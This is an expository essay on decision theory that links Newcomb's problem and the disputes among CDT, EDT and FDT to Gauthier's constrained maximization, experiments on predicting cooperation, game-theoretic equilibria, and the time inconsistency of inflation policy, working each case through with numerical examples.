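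### Dispositions that others can partly read

If other people can tell what kind of person an agent is, she might do better by becoming a different kind of person. David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for herself, so she defects in a one-shot Prisoners' Dilemma. (Defecting means confessing in the original story, or taking the thousand in Lewis's version, and cooperating means not doing so.) A constrained maximizer cooperates with those she believes share her disposition and defects against everyone else. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire the cooperative disposition because it brings the highest utility one can practically get from dealing with others, and once one has it, it is rational to act on it.

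If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would do better, since they would cooperate with one another and nobody could exploit them. Gauthier assumed only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Whether constrained maximizers still do better then depends on how often people judge one another's dispositions correctly.

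His condition is easiest to follow with numbers. Let a player get 3 if she defects while her partner cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if she cooperates while her partner defects. Let *c* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let *m* be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let *e* be the probability that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to recognise her, while the other recognises her and exploits her. In every other encounter both players get 1. On average the two dispositions bring:

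- Constrained: 1 + *c* × *m* − (1 − *c*) × *e*.
- Straightforward: 1 + *c* × *e* × 2.

The constrained maximizer does better when *cm* > (1 + *c*)*e*, which is the same as *m*/*e* > 1 + 1/*c*. Mutual recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times as likely if only a tenth is. Even if nearly everyone is constrained, it has to be more than twice as likely. Hardly anyone knows these rates, which an agent would need to know to choose her disposition on this basis.

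Acquiring the disposition is like making a resolution in the interview example. It comes before others read the agent and helps cause what they see, so CDT can recommend it. The disagreement is about what she should do later, when her partner has already decided to cooperate and defecting would bring her 3 instead of 2. Parfit's hitchhiker, who must persuade a driver that she will pay for her rescue once she is safe, has the same difficulty. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, reports Gauthier's conclusion that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme rather than maximize one's own utility. A causal theorist can accept that the disposition was worth acquiring and still deny that acting on it is rational.

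In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank proposed that people might keep their promises because emotions commit them to acts that a calculation would reject. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that guilt can stop people from cheating when they would benefit from it, and anger can lead them to punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* introduces the problem with Thomas Schelling's story of a kidnapper who now wants to let his victim go. She would gladly promise not to identify him, but they both know she will have no reason to keep the promise once she is free. If he could see that breaking her word would make her miserable, he could release her.

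Frank's theory requires that others can see the emotion and that it is hard to fake. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) point out in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* that even if most defectors find the display hard to fake, a mutation that let some of them produce it as easily as cooperators do would spread. *Emotions as strategic signals*, a review article, argues that Frank's theory is a version of Gauthier's constrained maximization, which has already met with "devastating criticism".

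However, Frank's honest person can be a CDT agent with unusual payoffs, while Gauthier wanted cooperation to be rational even for someone who would lose nothing by cheating. If guilt would take more than 1 off the value of cheating a cooperative partner, cheating is worth less than 2 to the agent, and under CDT she should cooperate with anyone she expects to cooperate.

### How well people predict cooperation

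Both theories work only if people can tell cooperators from defectors. Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested this in 1993, in an experiment that *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes and replicates. Ninety-nine strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a Prisoners' Dilemma for 3, 2, 1 or 0 dollars. They could make promises, but not binding ones. Each player predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

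Chance is not 50 percent here. When most players cooperate and most guessers expect them to, many guesses are right by luck. Sparks and colleagues therefore measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a guesser predicts cooperation from a cooperator with the odds that she predicts it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means that she can't tell them apart. They ran three studies of their own and pooled them with Frank's and with two replications by other researchers, Brosig (2002) and Reed and colleagues (2012). The table gives the results for their own studies and for Brosig's data, which they reanalysed:

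| Experiment | Players | Minutes of talk | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brosig | 143 | 10 | 2.58 (1.67–4.00) |
| Study 1 | 60 | 25 | 0.90 (0.47–1.73) |
| Study 2 | 84 | 30 | 2.19 (1.03–4.64) |
| Study 3 | 158 | 10–20 | 4.00 (1.69–9.50) |
| All six, pooled | 702 | 10–30 | 2.19 (1.34–3.57) |

These figures leave out players who openly said they would defect, since their partners always believed them. The results vary more than chance would explain, and players in Study 1 showed no ability to predict their partners' choices. Some players may also have cooperated out of ordinary prudence, to protect their reputations in future encounters. Sparks and colleagues doubt that students who have just talked face to face with others from their own university treat the game as their last encounter, whatever the experimenter promises. In Study 3, which had the highest odds ratio,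 the players did learn one another's decisions.

In all six experiments the players knew during the conversation that the game was coming, so their manner could reflect an intention they had already formed. To rule this out, Manson and colleagues recruited 105 students for a study called "Small Talk Among Strangers", had them talk in threes for ten minutes, and only then told them about the game. Each student could keep 3 dollars or transfer them to a partner, who would receive double. The students cooperated in 66 percent of their decisions. Of their 206 guesses about whether a partner had cooperated with them, 109 were right, against 108.1 expected by chance. Guessing "cooperate" every time would have been right in 136 cases.

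The students chose their own moves before guessing their partners', and 87 percent of their guesses matched their own moves. This suggests that they were projecting or justifying their own choices more than reading their partners. People who watched a video of the conversation did little better. Two earlier experiments with unannounced games found some accuracy, but one found it only among generally trusting participants. So there is only weak evidence that strangers can predict a decision before the other person has thought about it. The experiments with an announced game apply better to a candidate who has been dreading her interview all week.

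In a different design, the readers did worse than chance. Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, seated 14 students in full view of one another in each session. The students first played five games with unidentified partners, which showed how often each tended to cooperate. They could then choose whom to play, and they preferred the defectors. In the first set of sessions, 18 percent of the students who had never cooperated were chosen by more than one person, against 12 percent of those who had cooperated more than twice. In the second set, the figures were 22 and 3 percent. There were only 13 and 14 frequent cooperators, so the exact percentages mean little, but both sets showed the same preference. If an agent thought that this pattern applied to her, defecting would be a sign that others trusted her, and EDT, like CDT, would recommend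 defecting.

The pooled odds ratio of 2.19 is more favourable to Soares, and it can be converted into the kind of accuracy that the decision theories use. If guessers are equally good at spotting cooperators and defectors, they are right about each with a probability of 0.60. If they are better with one group than with the other, the same odds ratio gives a slightly lower average accuracy. For example, a guesser who expects cooperation from 75 percent of cooperators also expects it from 58 percent of defectors, which gives an average accuracy of 0.59.

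This isn't enough for Gauthier in a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If each person independently reads the others with 60% accuracy, two constrained maximizers recognise each other with a probability of 0.36, and a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one with a probability of 0.24. The first probability is only 1.5 times the second, and it would have to be more than twice the second even if almost everyone were a constrained maximizer.

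An accuracy of 0.60 is also too low for EDT to recommend cooperating in that game. Suppose a partner cooperates exactly when she expects the agent to. Defecting then brings a sure gain of 1, and having made a good impression is worth 2, so EDT recommends cooperating only if the partner's accuracy is above 0.75. At 0.60, an EDT agent expects 1.20 from cooperating and 1.80 from defecting, and so defects, as a CDT agent would. At this accuracy, the two theories disagree only if the sure gain is less than about a fifth of what the good impression is worth. The interview easily meets that condition, with 10 dollars at stake against 100,000, but a business deal in which cheating would bring in half as much as being trusted does not.

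Friends and colleagues may be better judges than strangers, but these experiments provide little evidence about them. In Brosig's data, the few players who already knew each other predicted every decision correctly. In Study 1, players who already knew each other were right 70 percent of the time, below the 74.5 percent expected by chance.

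## Expectations about behaviour in games and in economic policy

The experiments with strangers measured how often one player's expectation of another was right, whereas game theorists usually assume that it is. In a Nash equilibrium, each player correctly expects what the others will do and chooses the best reply to their strategies. Despite predicting one another accurately, the players reason as two-boxers do.

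### Correct expectations that stay fixed

Suppose a tourist books a table for tomorrow evening, either for a five-course dinner or for a single dish. He will leave town after the meal and never come back. In the morning the restaurant's owner buys either good or cheap ingredients, without looking at the bookings. The payoffs, with the owner's first, are:

| | Tourist booked the dinner | Tourist booked a single dish |
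| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner buys good ingredients | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Owner buys cheap ingredients | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is cheap ingredients and a single dish, although both players would prefer good ingredients and the dinner. If the tourist expected good ingredients and the owner bought them, his expectation would be correct. But nothing the owner buys this morning can change his booking, so she could get 3 instead of 2 by buying cheap ones. In the equilibrium, she has no reason to switch, because with his booking fixed, good ingredients would bring her 0 instead of 1.

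This is how a CDT agent reasons, since she too holds fixed whatever her act does not cause. Sugden (1991), in a survey of rational choice theory, traces the practice to Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which events such as the weather are independent of what the agent does. Game theorists treat an opponent's strategies as events of this kind. Sugden points out that Savage's axioms don't strictly allow this, because nobody can describe a strategy without mentioning the game, which includes the agent's own options.

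Sugden also explains why the expectations should be correct. Suppose both players know the rules of the game and know that they are both rational, and it can be proved from these facts that the owner must buy cheap ingredients. The tourist can work through the same proof, so he expects cheap ingredients and books accordingly. If reasoning leads to one strategy for each player, those strategies must therefore be best replies to each other. The tourist needs to know nothing about the owner except her payoffs and that she is rational.

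The argument does not show that rationality always determines which strategy a player should choose. In a version of the coin game Matching Pennies that Sugden discusses, each player shows heads with probability one third in the only equilibrium. But a player who expects this of her opponent does equally well with heads or tails, so she has no reason to choose heads one time in three. The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed interpreting the one third as her opponent's belief about what she will do. An equilibrium then consists of expectations, and players do not need to choose at random.

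An expectation can be correct in equilibrium without being accurate in the sense that matters in Newcomb's problem. The tourist is certain to be right if the owner buys cheap ingredients, but if she had bought good ones, he would still have booked a single dish and been wrong. His average accuracy over her two acts is 0.5, the same as for the machine that prints "both" for everybody. Her sure gain is 1 and the larger booking is worth 2 to her, so Lewis's threshold is 0.75. Since his accuracy is below that threshold, an EDT agent with these beliefs buys cheap ingredients too.

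In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) explain the dispute about Newcomb's problem in the same way. Two-boxers think that a correct prediction would have been wrong if they had chosen differently, while one-boxers think that it would still have been correct. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) also conclude that the two answers rest on different assumptions about how the choice and the prediction are related.

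### Expectations that move with the choice

Some game theorists have dropped the assumption that expectations stay fixed. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) imagine two large firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing always brings a small reward, and being sued costs a great deal, so this is a Prisoners' Dilemma. But each firm must first discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak.

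Suppose a firm would gain 1 million dollars by suing its rival and lose 20 million if the rival sued it. The firm expects the rival not to sue, but thinks that its own decision to sue would have a 10 percent chance of leaking, and that the rival would then sue as well. The expected value of suing is 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1 million dollars, and the value of not suing is zero, so the firm does not sue. If the chance of a leak were 3 percent, the expected value of suing would be 0.4 million and the firm would sue. In general, the firm does not sue when the probability of a leak times the cost of being sued exceeds the reward for suing.

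Halpern and Pass call such players translucent. A translucent player has a belief about what the others are doing and, for each alternative strategy, a belief about what they would do if she switched to it. Her strategy is rational if its expected payoff under her present belief is at least as high as the expected payoff of each alternative under the corresponding belief. Standard game theory is the special case in which switching leaves her belief unchanged.

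This makes it harder to rule a strategy out. Ordinary dominance compares two strategies against the same move by the opponent, and by that standard suing is always better. But if the opponent's move may change with one's own, a strategy is ruled out only when its best possible outcome is worse than the other strategy's worst. Not suing could bring 0, while suing could bring a loss of 19 million, so a rational firm could still choose not to sue.

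Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player *c* and gives her partner *b*. She intends to cooperate and thinks that her partner will cooperate with probability *β*. If she changed her mind, she thinks, he would notice with probability *α* and defect. Her two options are then worth:

- Cooperating: *βb* − *c*.
- Switching to defection: (1 − *α*)*βb*.

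She cooperates if *αβb* > *c*. In the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so *αβ* has to exceed 0.5. This agrees with the accuracy of 0.75 that EDT required in the same game, because at that accuracy a partner cooperates with 75 percent of cooperators and 25 percent of defectors, a difference of 0.5.

Capraro and Halpern want to explain why people cooperate even in anonymous laboratory games. They suggest that people bring beliefs from ordinary life, where others often notice a change of plan. They also cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. Whether the partner would really notice does not matter in the model, because only the player's beliefs enter into her calculation.

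But the firms' problem is not a Newcomb problem. The decision to sue causes the leak, and the leak causes the rival to sue, so the case fails the test for the same reason as the case of the sisters with the open door. A CDT agent who knew about the leak would not sue either. A firm is in the same position as the candidate who has resolved to be bold and is already in the room if it told its board that it would not sue and the rival has since made its final choice. Filing the suit after all would then be worth another million whatever the rival chose.

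Fourny and colleagues don't rely on leaks. Their players assume that the others will have foreseen whatever they choose. In one of their examples, Peter can stay out or trust Mary. If he stays out, both get 0. If he trusts her, she can honour his trust, and both get 1, or she can cheat, and she gets 2 while he loses 1. Game theorists normally solve such a game by reasoning backwards from the last move. Mary would cheat, so Peter stays out.

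A Perfect Prediction Equilibrium is an outcome that would still come about if everyone had foreseen it. The players find it by striking out whatever could not have been foreseen correctly:

1. Suppose they foresee that Peter will trust Mary and that she will cheat. Peter can avoid the loss by staying out, so he stays out, and what they foresaw does not happen. They strike this outcome out.
2. Peter now compares 0 for staying out with 1 for trusting Mary, because trust can only end in her keeping faith. He trusts her.
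3. Cheating is no longer among the possible outcomes, so Mary keeps faith, and each of them gets 1.

Fourny and colleagues prove that this procedure leaves exactly one outcome in every finite two-player game without chance in which the players see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes. No other outcome is better for both players.

But Mary makes her choice after Peter has trusted her. A CDT agent in her place takes the 2, and so does an EDT agent, because she has already seen what Peter did and cheating is no evidence against it. The driver and the hitchhiker in Parfit's story are in the same position as Peter and Mary. Fourny and colleagues reply that if Mary were going to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and she would never have had her turn. This works if both of them reason that way. If only Peter does, he trusts her and loses 1, and if only Mary does, he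 stays out. The model also doesn't cover a Peter who foresees her choice correctly six times in ten.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends the idea to simultaneous choices, where the prediction takes place "in another room" instead of in the past. The players repeatedly eliminate every outcome that gives one of them less than that player could guarantee. At the restaurant, the owner can guarantee herself 1 with cheap ingredients, and the tourist can guarantee himself 1 with a single dish. This eliminates the two outcomes in which one of them gets 0. Good ingredients now guarantee the owner 2, so the remaining outcome with cheap ingredients is eliminated too, and she serves a good dinner. Fourny notes that the players' belief in their mutual transparency doesn't have to be true, and that someone who sincerely thinks she is transparent is less likely to betray others.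 But if only the owner holds this belief, she will buy good ingredients even for a tourist who has booked a single dish.

### When the expectation is itself part of the payoff

The expectations discussed so far matter because somebody acts on them. In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which payoffs can depend directly on what people believe. In these games, being expected to do something can be good or bad for a player even if nobody acts on that expectation.

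For example, a guest can bring her host a cake, which lowers her payoff by 4 because of the money and trouble. If the host expected a cake with probability *e*, guilt at disappointing him lowers her payoff by 10*e* when she arrives without one, so she brings it when *e* is above 0.4. If he is sure that she will bring a cake, she brings one, and if he is sure that she won't, she doesn't, so he would be right in either case. His expectation is a prediction that affects her payoff, and nothing she does on the day can change what he expected. But she isn't in a Newcomb problem, because which act is better for her depends on what he expected.

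A small change turns this into a Newcomb problem. Suppose the guest feels no guilt but enjoys the thought, on her way there, that her host considers her generous. This thought is worth 10*e* to her whether or not she has a cake with her. Leaving the cake at home then saves her 4 whatever he expects, so CDT recommends leaving it. EDT recommends bringing it if his average accuracy about her is above 0.7.

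In *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, Geanakoplos (1996) used this framework to explain how an additional option can leave someone worse off. A man who could take only the opaque box would find the million in it. Once he can also take both boxes, which is the dominant choice, the predictor expects him to do so and leaves the opaque box empty. Similarly, an executioner who is free to change his mind about the day finds it harder to surprise his prisoner, because the prisoner takes this freedom into account.

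### The inflation problem

Governments can suffer from having too many options in the same way. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where a government would prefer people not to build. Once there are houses on it, the government's best option is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build there, and the government ends up paying for the levees. It would have been better off unable to build them.

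Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if each decision is the best one at the time, given what people have already done and how the government will make its later decisions, which is in the same way. They showed that the consistent policy is generally not the best policy overall, a problem economists now call time inconsistency. It arises because the policymaker, even if she considers every future effect of a decision, doesn't take into account that people acted earlier on their expectation of it. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that, surprisingly, Kydland and Prescott showed the problem can arise even in a society of identical households, where interests don't conflict.

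Their best-known example is inflation. Employers and workers agree on wages before they know how much prices will rise. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper for firms and unemployment falls for a while. Unexpected inflation also makes government debt cheaper to repay. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, estimated that each extra percentage point cut the real value of American public debt, then around a trillion dollars, by about 10 billion dollars.

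Barro and Gordon express the government's loss as a cost of inflation minus a benefit from surprise. Write *π* for inflation in percent and *π*ᵉ for the inflation that the public expected. With convenient numbers for the weights, the loss is:

½*π*² − 4(*π* − *π*ᵉ)

Raising inflation slightly adds to the first term at the rate *π* and reduces the loss through the second at the rate 4. The government therefore does best to raise inflation until it reaches 4 percent. What the public expected affects the size of the loss but not the best choice. The losses for inflation of 0 and 4 percent are:

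| | Public expected 0 | Public expected 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government chooses 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Government chooses 4 | −8 | 8 |

A negative loss is a gain. In both columns, the government's loss is 8 lower with 4 percent inflation than with none. The public can work this out, so it expects 4 percent, wages rise to match, and the government ends up with a loss of 8. If the public had expected stable prices and got them, unemployment would have been no higher and the loss would have been 0. A government that chose zero inflation when the public expected 4 percent would do worst of all, because wages would already have risen to match inflation that never came.

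According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, a history of this debate, the case for binding rules suffered until 1977 from the "apparent dominance of discretion". A government with a free hand could adopt any desirable policy, so a rule seemed to add nothing. In 1977, Kydland and Prescott answered that a free hand changes what people expect. They won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for the article that made this argument. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, used similar reasoning to explain why actual governments might produce too much inflation even though they gain nothing from it on average.

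The table has the structure of Newcomb's problem. The economists Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter presented the government's choice as an application of it in *Rational expectations of government policy* (1982). In *An economic Newcomb problem* (1989), the philosopher John Broome called the theory of rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". In his version, the government decides whether to expand the money supply. An unexpected expansion raises employment, an expected one only causes inflation, and failing to expand when the public expects it causes a recession.

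### Whether the public predicts this government

The payoffs fit Broome's description. Surprise is worth 8 to the government, and having the public expect stable prices is worth 16, so the threshold accuracy is again 0.75. If the public were right 90 percent of the time whether the government chose zero or 4, an EDT government would expect a loss of 1.6 from choosing zero and 6.4 from choosing 4, so it would choose zero. A CDT government would choose 4.

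The government's decision also comes too late to affect wages that employers and workers have already agreed. It can affect the wages they agree next year through the government's reputation, but a CDT government already takes that effect into account.

The public's forecast is less clearly accurate in the required sense. The Minneapolis Fed's *Monetary policy cannot systematically stimulate the economy to lower unemployment rates* explains that people with rational expectations use the available information about the future, including information about government policy, and do not keep repeating past mistakes. The public can meet this standard by being right about what governments actually do, even if it would have been wrong about a government that did something else.

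The government can also choose intermediate rates of inflation. Suppose it estimates that the public's expectation tends to be *k* points higher for each extra point of inflation it chooses. An EDT government then chooses inflation of 4(1 − *k*) percent. If *k* is 0, it chooses 4 percent, as a CDT government does. If *k* is one half, it chooses 2 percent, and if *k* is 1, it chooses zero. Whether Broome's comparison holds therefore depends on *k*.

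In Barro and Gordon's model, people forecast inflation by "solving out the policymaker's optimization problem". Like the tourist, they reason about the position and not the person who holds it. From the weights in the formula, they get 4 percent for any government that has those weights and is free to choose the inflation rate. If one such government chose zero for no apparent reason, the forecast would still have been 4 percent, so *k* is 0 and EDT and CDT agree.

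Kydland and Prescott thought the public knows somewhat more than this. They argued that a change of administration immediately changes expectations if the new government cares more or less about unemployment than the old one. If the weight on surprise were 1 instead of 4, the public would correctly expect inflation of 1 percent. A statistician who compared many governments would find that inflation and expected inflation are almost perfectly correlated. But a government that knows its own weight is 4 also knows that the public based its forecast on that weight. If it chooses zero inflation, it learns nothing new about what the public expected, so its own *k* is still 0.

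FDT gives the same answer as long as the public thinks only about incentives. Barro and Gordon's public assumes that the policymaker treats expectations as given, as a CDT agent would. If this public mistakes an FDT government for a CDT one, the government's own reasoning had no influence on the forecast. Its loss is 16 if it chooses zero inflation and 8 if it chooses 4 percent, so it chooses 4 percent.

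The result changes if people have studied how these particular officials make decisions. Suppose they have followed the head of the central bank through several crises and formed a view about whether she gives in to the temptation to surprise them. Their forecast then depends on how she reasons, and an FDT agent in her position would choose zero if the public were good enough at judging this. An EDT agent would do the same if her choice gave her new evidence about the forecast. Kydland and Prescott say that their own argument requires only that the public have some idea of how policy responds to conditions. This partial predictability is enough to make discretion harmful, but it doesn't mean that every government with discretion faces a Newcomb problem on which the theories disagree.

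### What rules and delegation change

Suppose the government can bind itself to an inflation rate before anyone agrees on wages. Barro and Gordon describe this as choosing inflation and expected inflation together, because people who know the rule expect the government to follow it. The surprise term in the formula is then zero, so the loss is ½*π*² and the best rule is zero inflation. This is a form of precommitment, which CDT supports.

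Once wages are settled, the government is again tempted to break the rule, because if the public trusts it, choosing 4 percent inflation cuts the government's loss from 0 to −8. The rule therefore needs some form of enforcement. Barro and Gordon show that the government's fear of losing its reputation can partly replace a legal rule. However, this fear can't sustain zero inflation if the public withholds its trust for only one period, because the government would gain 8 now and lose 8 a period later, and it discounts the later loss.

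In some fields people already take rules for granted. Once somebody has invented something, letting everyone copy it would be most efficient, so a government with complete discretion would refuse the patent. Kydland and Prescott point out that few people would seriously propose this. They ask instead how long patents should last to give inventors enough reason to invent. A law against building houses on the flood plain is a similar remedy.

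Delegation works differently, because someone is still free to choose inflation each year, but that person's aims differ from the government's. If a central banker gives surprise a weight of 1 instead of 4, she chooses inflation of 1 percent. The public expects 1 percent, and the loss by the government's own formula is 0.5 instead of 8. If she gives surprise no weight at all, zero inflation is her best choice whatever people expect, so she doesn't have to resist temptation or believe that the public has foreseen her choice. She is like the candidate who promised to pay a friend if she was timid in this respect. This works only if the public believes that the government will leave her alone. If ministers can overrule her after wages are settled, people will forecast what the ministers would do and expect 4 percent again.

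## Checking how the prediction is connected with the choice

A forecast of a central banker's decision may be based on her incentives or on a study of how she reasons. The two forecasts can have the same track record and still matter differently to her decision, because only the second depends on how she makes it. To tell such cases apart, an agent has to ask what the prediction is based on. The simplest example is a predictor who knows a single fact about each person.

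### A predictor who knows one fact

Suppose half the people who face Newcomb's problem are Scots and half are English, and that 70 percent of the Scots and 40 percent of the English take one box. The predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and leaves it empty for the English. He is right about 70 percent of the Scots and 60 percent of the English, or 65 percent of people overall. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested a predictor of this kind, without the figures, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019).

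One visitor grew up with adoptive parents and doesn't know where she was born. In every 200 visitors, 70 Scots and 40 English take one box, so 63.6 percent of one-boxers are Scots. Another 30 Scots and 60 English take both, so a third of two-boxers are Scots. If she treats herself as a typical visitor, her expectations are:

- One-boxing: 0.63636 × 1,000,000 = about 636,364 dollars.
- Two-boxing: 0.33333 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = about 334,333 dollars.

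As an EDT agent, she takes one box. But suppose that before choosing she finds her birth certificate, showing that she was born in Edinburgh. Now she knows that the box is full, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. She takes both, as a CDT agent would have done even without the certificate. If it had shown Leeds instead, one-boxing would have been worth $0 and two-boxing $1,000, and she would also have taken both.

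Her nationality *screens off* her act from the prediction, which means that once she knows it, her act gives her no further evidence about what the predictor expected. Lewis's accuracy formula reflects this. Before she found the certificate, her estimate of the predictor's accuracy was 0.667 if she took both boxes and 0.636 if she took one, an average of about 0.65. Afterwards she knows he is right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both, an average of 0.5. The average is always 0.5 when something she knows screens off her act, because the probability that he expected two-boxing is then the same whatever she does, and so the two accuracies sum to 1. Since the threshold is above 0.5 for any sure gain, EDT and CDT agree.

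Neal excludes such cases from Newcomb's problem by definition. He requires that nothing a participant knows changes the probability that the prediction is right, given her act. This includes private facts about herself and how her deliberation is going. By that standard, a visitor who knows her nationality and the predictor's method does not face a Newcomb problem, although the predictor is right for 65 percent of visitors.

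Someone who knows one fact that the predictor used may still learn about the prediction from her own choice. Suppose he also talked to each visitor, and within each nationality was right about 60 percent of one-boxers and 60 percent of two-boxers. A Scot could then expect 600,000 dollars if she one-boxed and 401,000 if she two-boxed, so an EDT agent would take one box.

The statistics may also mislead the visitor without a birth certificate, because they describe visitors in general, who choose for all sorts of reasons. If she chooses by calculating expected utility, and would have done the same calculation if she had been born in the other country, her choice is not evidence of where she was born. Her probability that she is Scottish stays at one half, so she takes both boxes, as she would if a coin toss had decided whether the opaque box was filled. Knowing how she makes decisions can therefore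 screen off her act from the prediction, even if she doesn't know the fact that the predictor used.

### The smoking lesion

Defenders of EDT have used the same idea to answer the best-known objection to it, the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives 99 percent of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1 percent of people without the lesion get this cancer. The agent can't observe whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000.

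Suppose that 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers have the lesion. A smoker then escapes cancer with a probability of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.206, and a non-smoker with a probability of 0.794. An EDT agent who uses these figures gets:

- Smoking: 206,000 + 1,000 = 207,000 dollars.
- Refraining: 794,000 dollars.

An EDT agent gives up smoking, although this does nothing for her health. A CDT agent uses the same probability of cancer for both acts, so she smokes. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, almost everyone agrees that advising the agent to refrain is wrong.

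The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that EDT doesn't give this advice. Ahmed also endorses a version of his argument, which is known as the tickle defence. The lesion presumably leads people to smoke by giving them a craving they can feel, the "tickle". Suppose that among 100 people with a strong craving, 90 have the lesion and 70 smoke. If the lesion affects smoking only through the craving, 63 of the 70 smokers have it, and so do 27 of the 30 who refrain, which is 90 percent in both groups. An agent who feels the craving therefore already knows that she is 90 percent likely to have the lesion, and her choice doesn't change that. Her chance of escaping cancer is 0.108 whatever she does, so smoking is worth 109,000 dollars to her and refraining 108,000, and EDT recommends smoking.

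The defence depends on how the lesion works and on how well the agent knows herself. If the craving is too faint for her to notice, smoking is still evidence of the lesion. It is also evidence if the lesion has a second effect, such as weakening people's resolve after they have decided to refrain, because two people who feel the same craving may then differ in a way that neither can detect until one of them smokes.

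Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent who relies on the tickle defence also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They are right if the predictor detected only an inclination that the agent can feel herself, since the inclination then has the same role as the craving. But a good predictor may have foreseen that she would feel inclined to take both boxes, reconsider, and take one. In that case, nothing she notices when she starts deliberating will screen off her final choice from the prediction. Neal's condition requires a predictor whose accuracy does not depend on inclinations like these.

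### Calculators and lesions

An FDT agent also smokes, whether or not she can feel a craving. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why with the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each and one displays 7336, we can be fairly sure that the other does too, even if they differ in design. The possibility of a hardware fault weakens this inference but doesn't destroy it. The outputs match because both depend on the same sum, which is what subjunctive dependence means. If both calculators are also pink, that match is only a correlation, because the second would still be pink if the first one's owner had bought a green one instead.

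A predictor who has modeled how the agent decides is like the second calculator. A lesion has no such model, and it does not depend on what the agent's decision procedure outputs. When an FDT agent imagines her procedure outputting "smoke", she therefore keeps the probability of cancer the same. Likewise, even without her birth certificate, she holds her probability of being Scottish fixed and takes both boxes.

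To show that the distinction matters, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two ways to bind herself. The first commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the prediction. The second commits her never to smoke and takes effect before any cancer spreads. She accepts the first because CDT supports precommitting to one-boxing. She refuses the second because it would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking without changing her chance of cancer.

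This suggests checking everyday cases by asking whether an earlier commitment would have changed what the other person expected. Even if an English visitor had sworn to take only one box, the predictor who goes by nationality would still have left that box empty. But the check can miss a connection if no commitment comes early enough. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions a predictor who examines the agent's DNA at birth. No promise the agent makes as an adult can affect that prediction. But if the predictor somehow used the DNA to work out how she would reason as an adult, her reasoning and his model would still be connected, like two calculators doing the same calculation, and FDT would recommend one-boxing.

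### Objections to the distinction

MacAskill's first objection is that most predictors, unlike the second calculator, don't run the agent's decision procedure or anything similar. They might use her nationality or her past choices, or paint the transparent box in her favourite colour so that she struggles to leave it behind. FDT therefore recommends two-boxing in all these cases. But the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the prediction. MacAskill thinks that if FDT recommends one-boxing only against an unusual kind of predictor, it has lost much of its original motivation.

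Abram Demski, who defends FDT, replied in the comments on MacAskill's post. He agrees that FDT seems to recommend two-boxing more often than its supporters would like, but he is not sure that one-boxing is right when the prediction method is this weak. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems from functional ones, and thinks supporters of FDT may want to one-box only in the functional ones. He also suggests that people who fit a statistical pattern may share some of the reasoning behind it. For example, perhaps a tenth of all Scots read a fairy tale as children that influenced how they and the agent think about the boxes. If her reasoning had led her to one-box, theirs might have too. With the figures above, that would raise the share of one-boxers among Scots from 70 to at most 80 percent, and the predictor would fill their boxes as before. Demski grants that a connection this weak might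 not change the prediction.

MacAskill's examples are also less of a problem for FDT than they seem. People usually know their own nationality, past choices and favourite colour. If the agent knows that the predictor relied only on one of these, that fact screens off her act from the prediction, and EDT recommends two-boxing too. FDT and EDT disagree only if she doesn't know the fact or doesn't know that the predictor used it. People often don't know what a predictor used. Job applicants, for example, seldom find out what the interviewer noticed.

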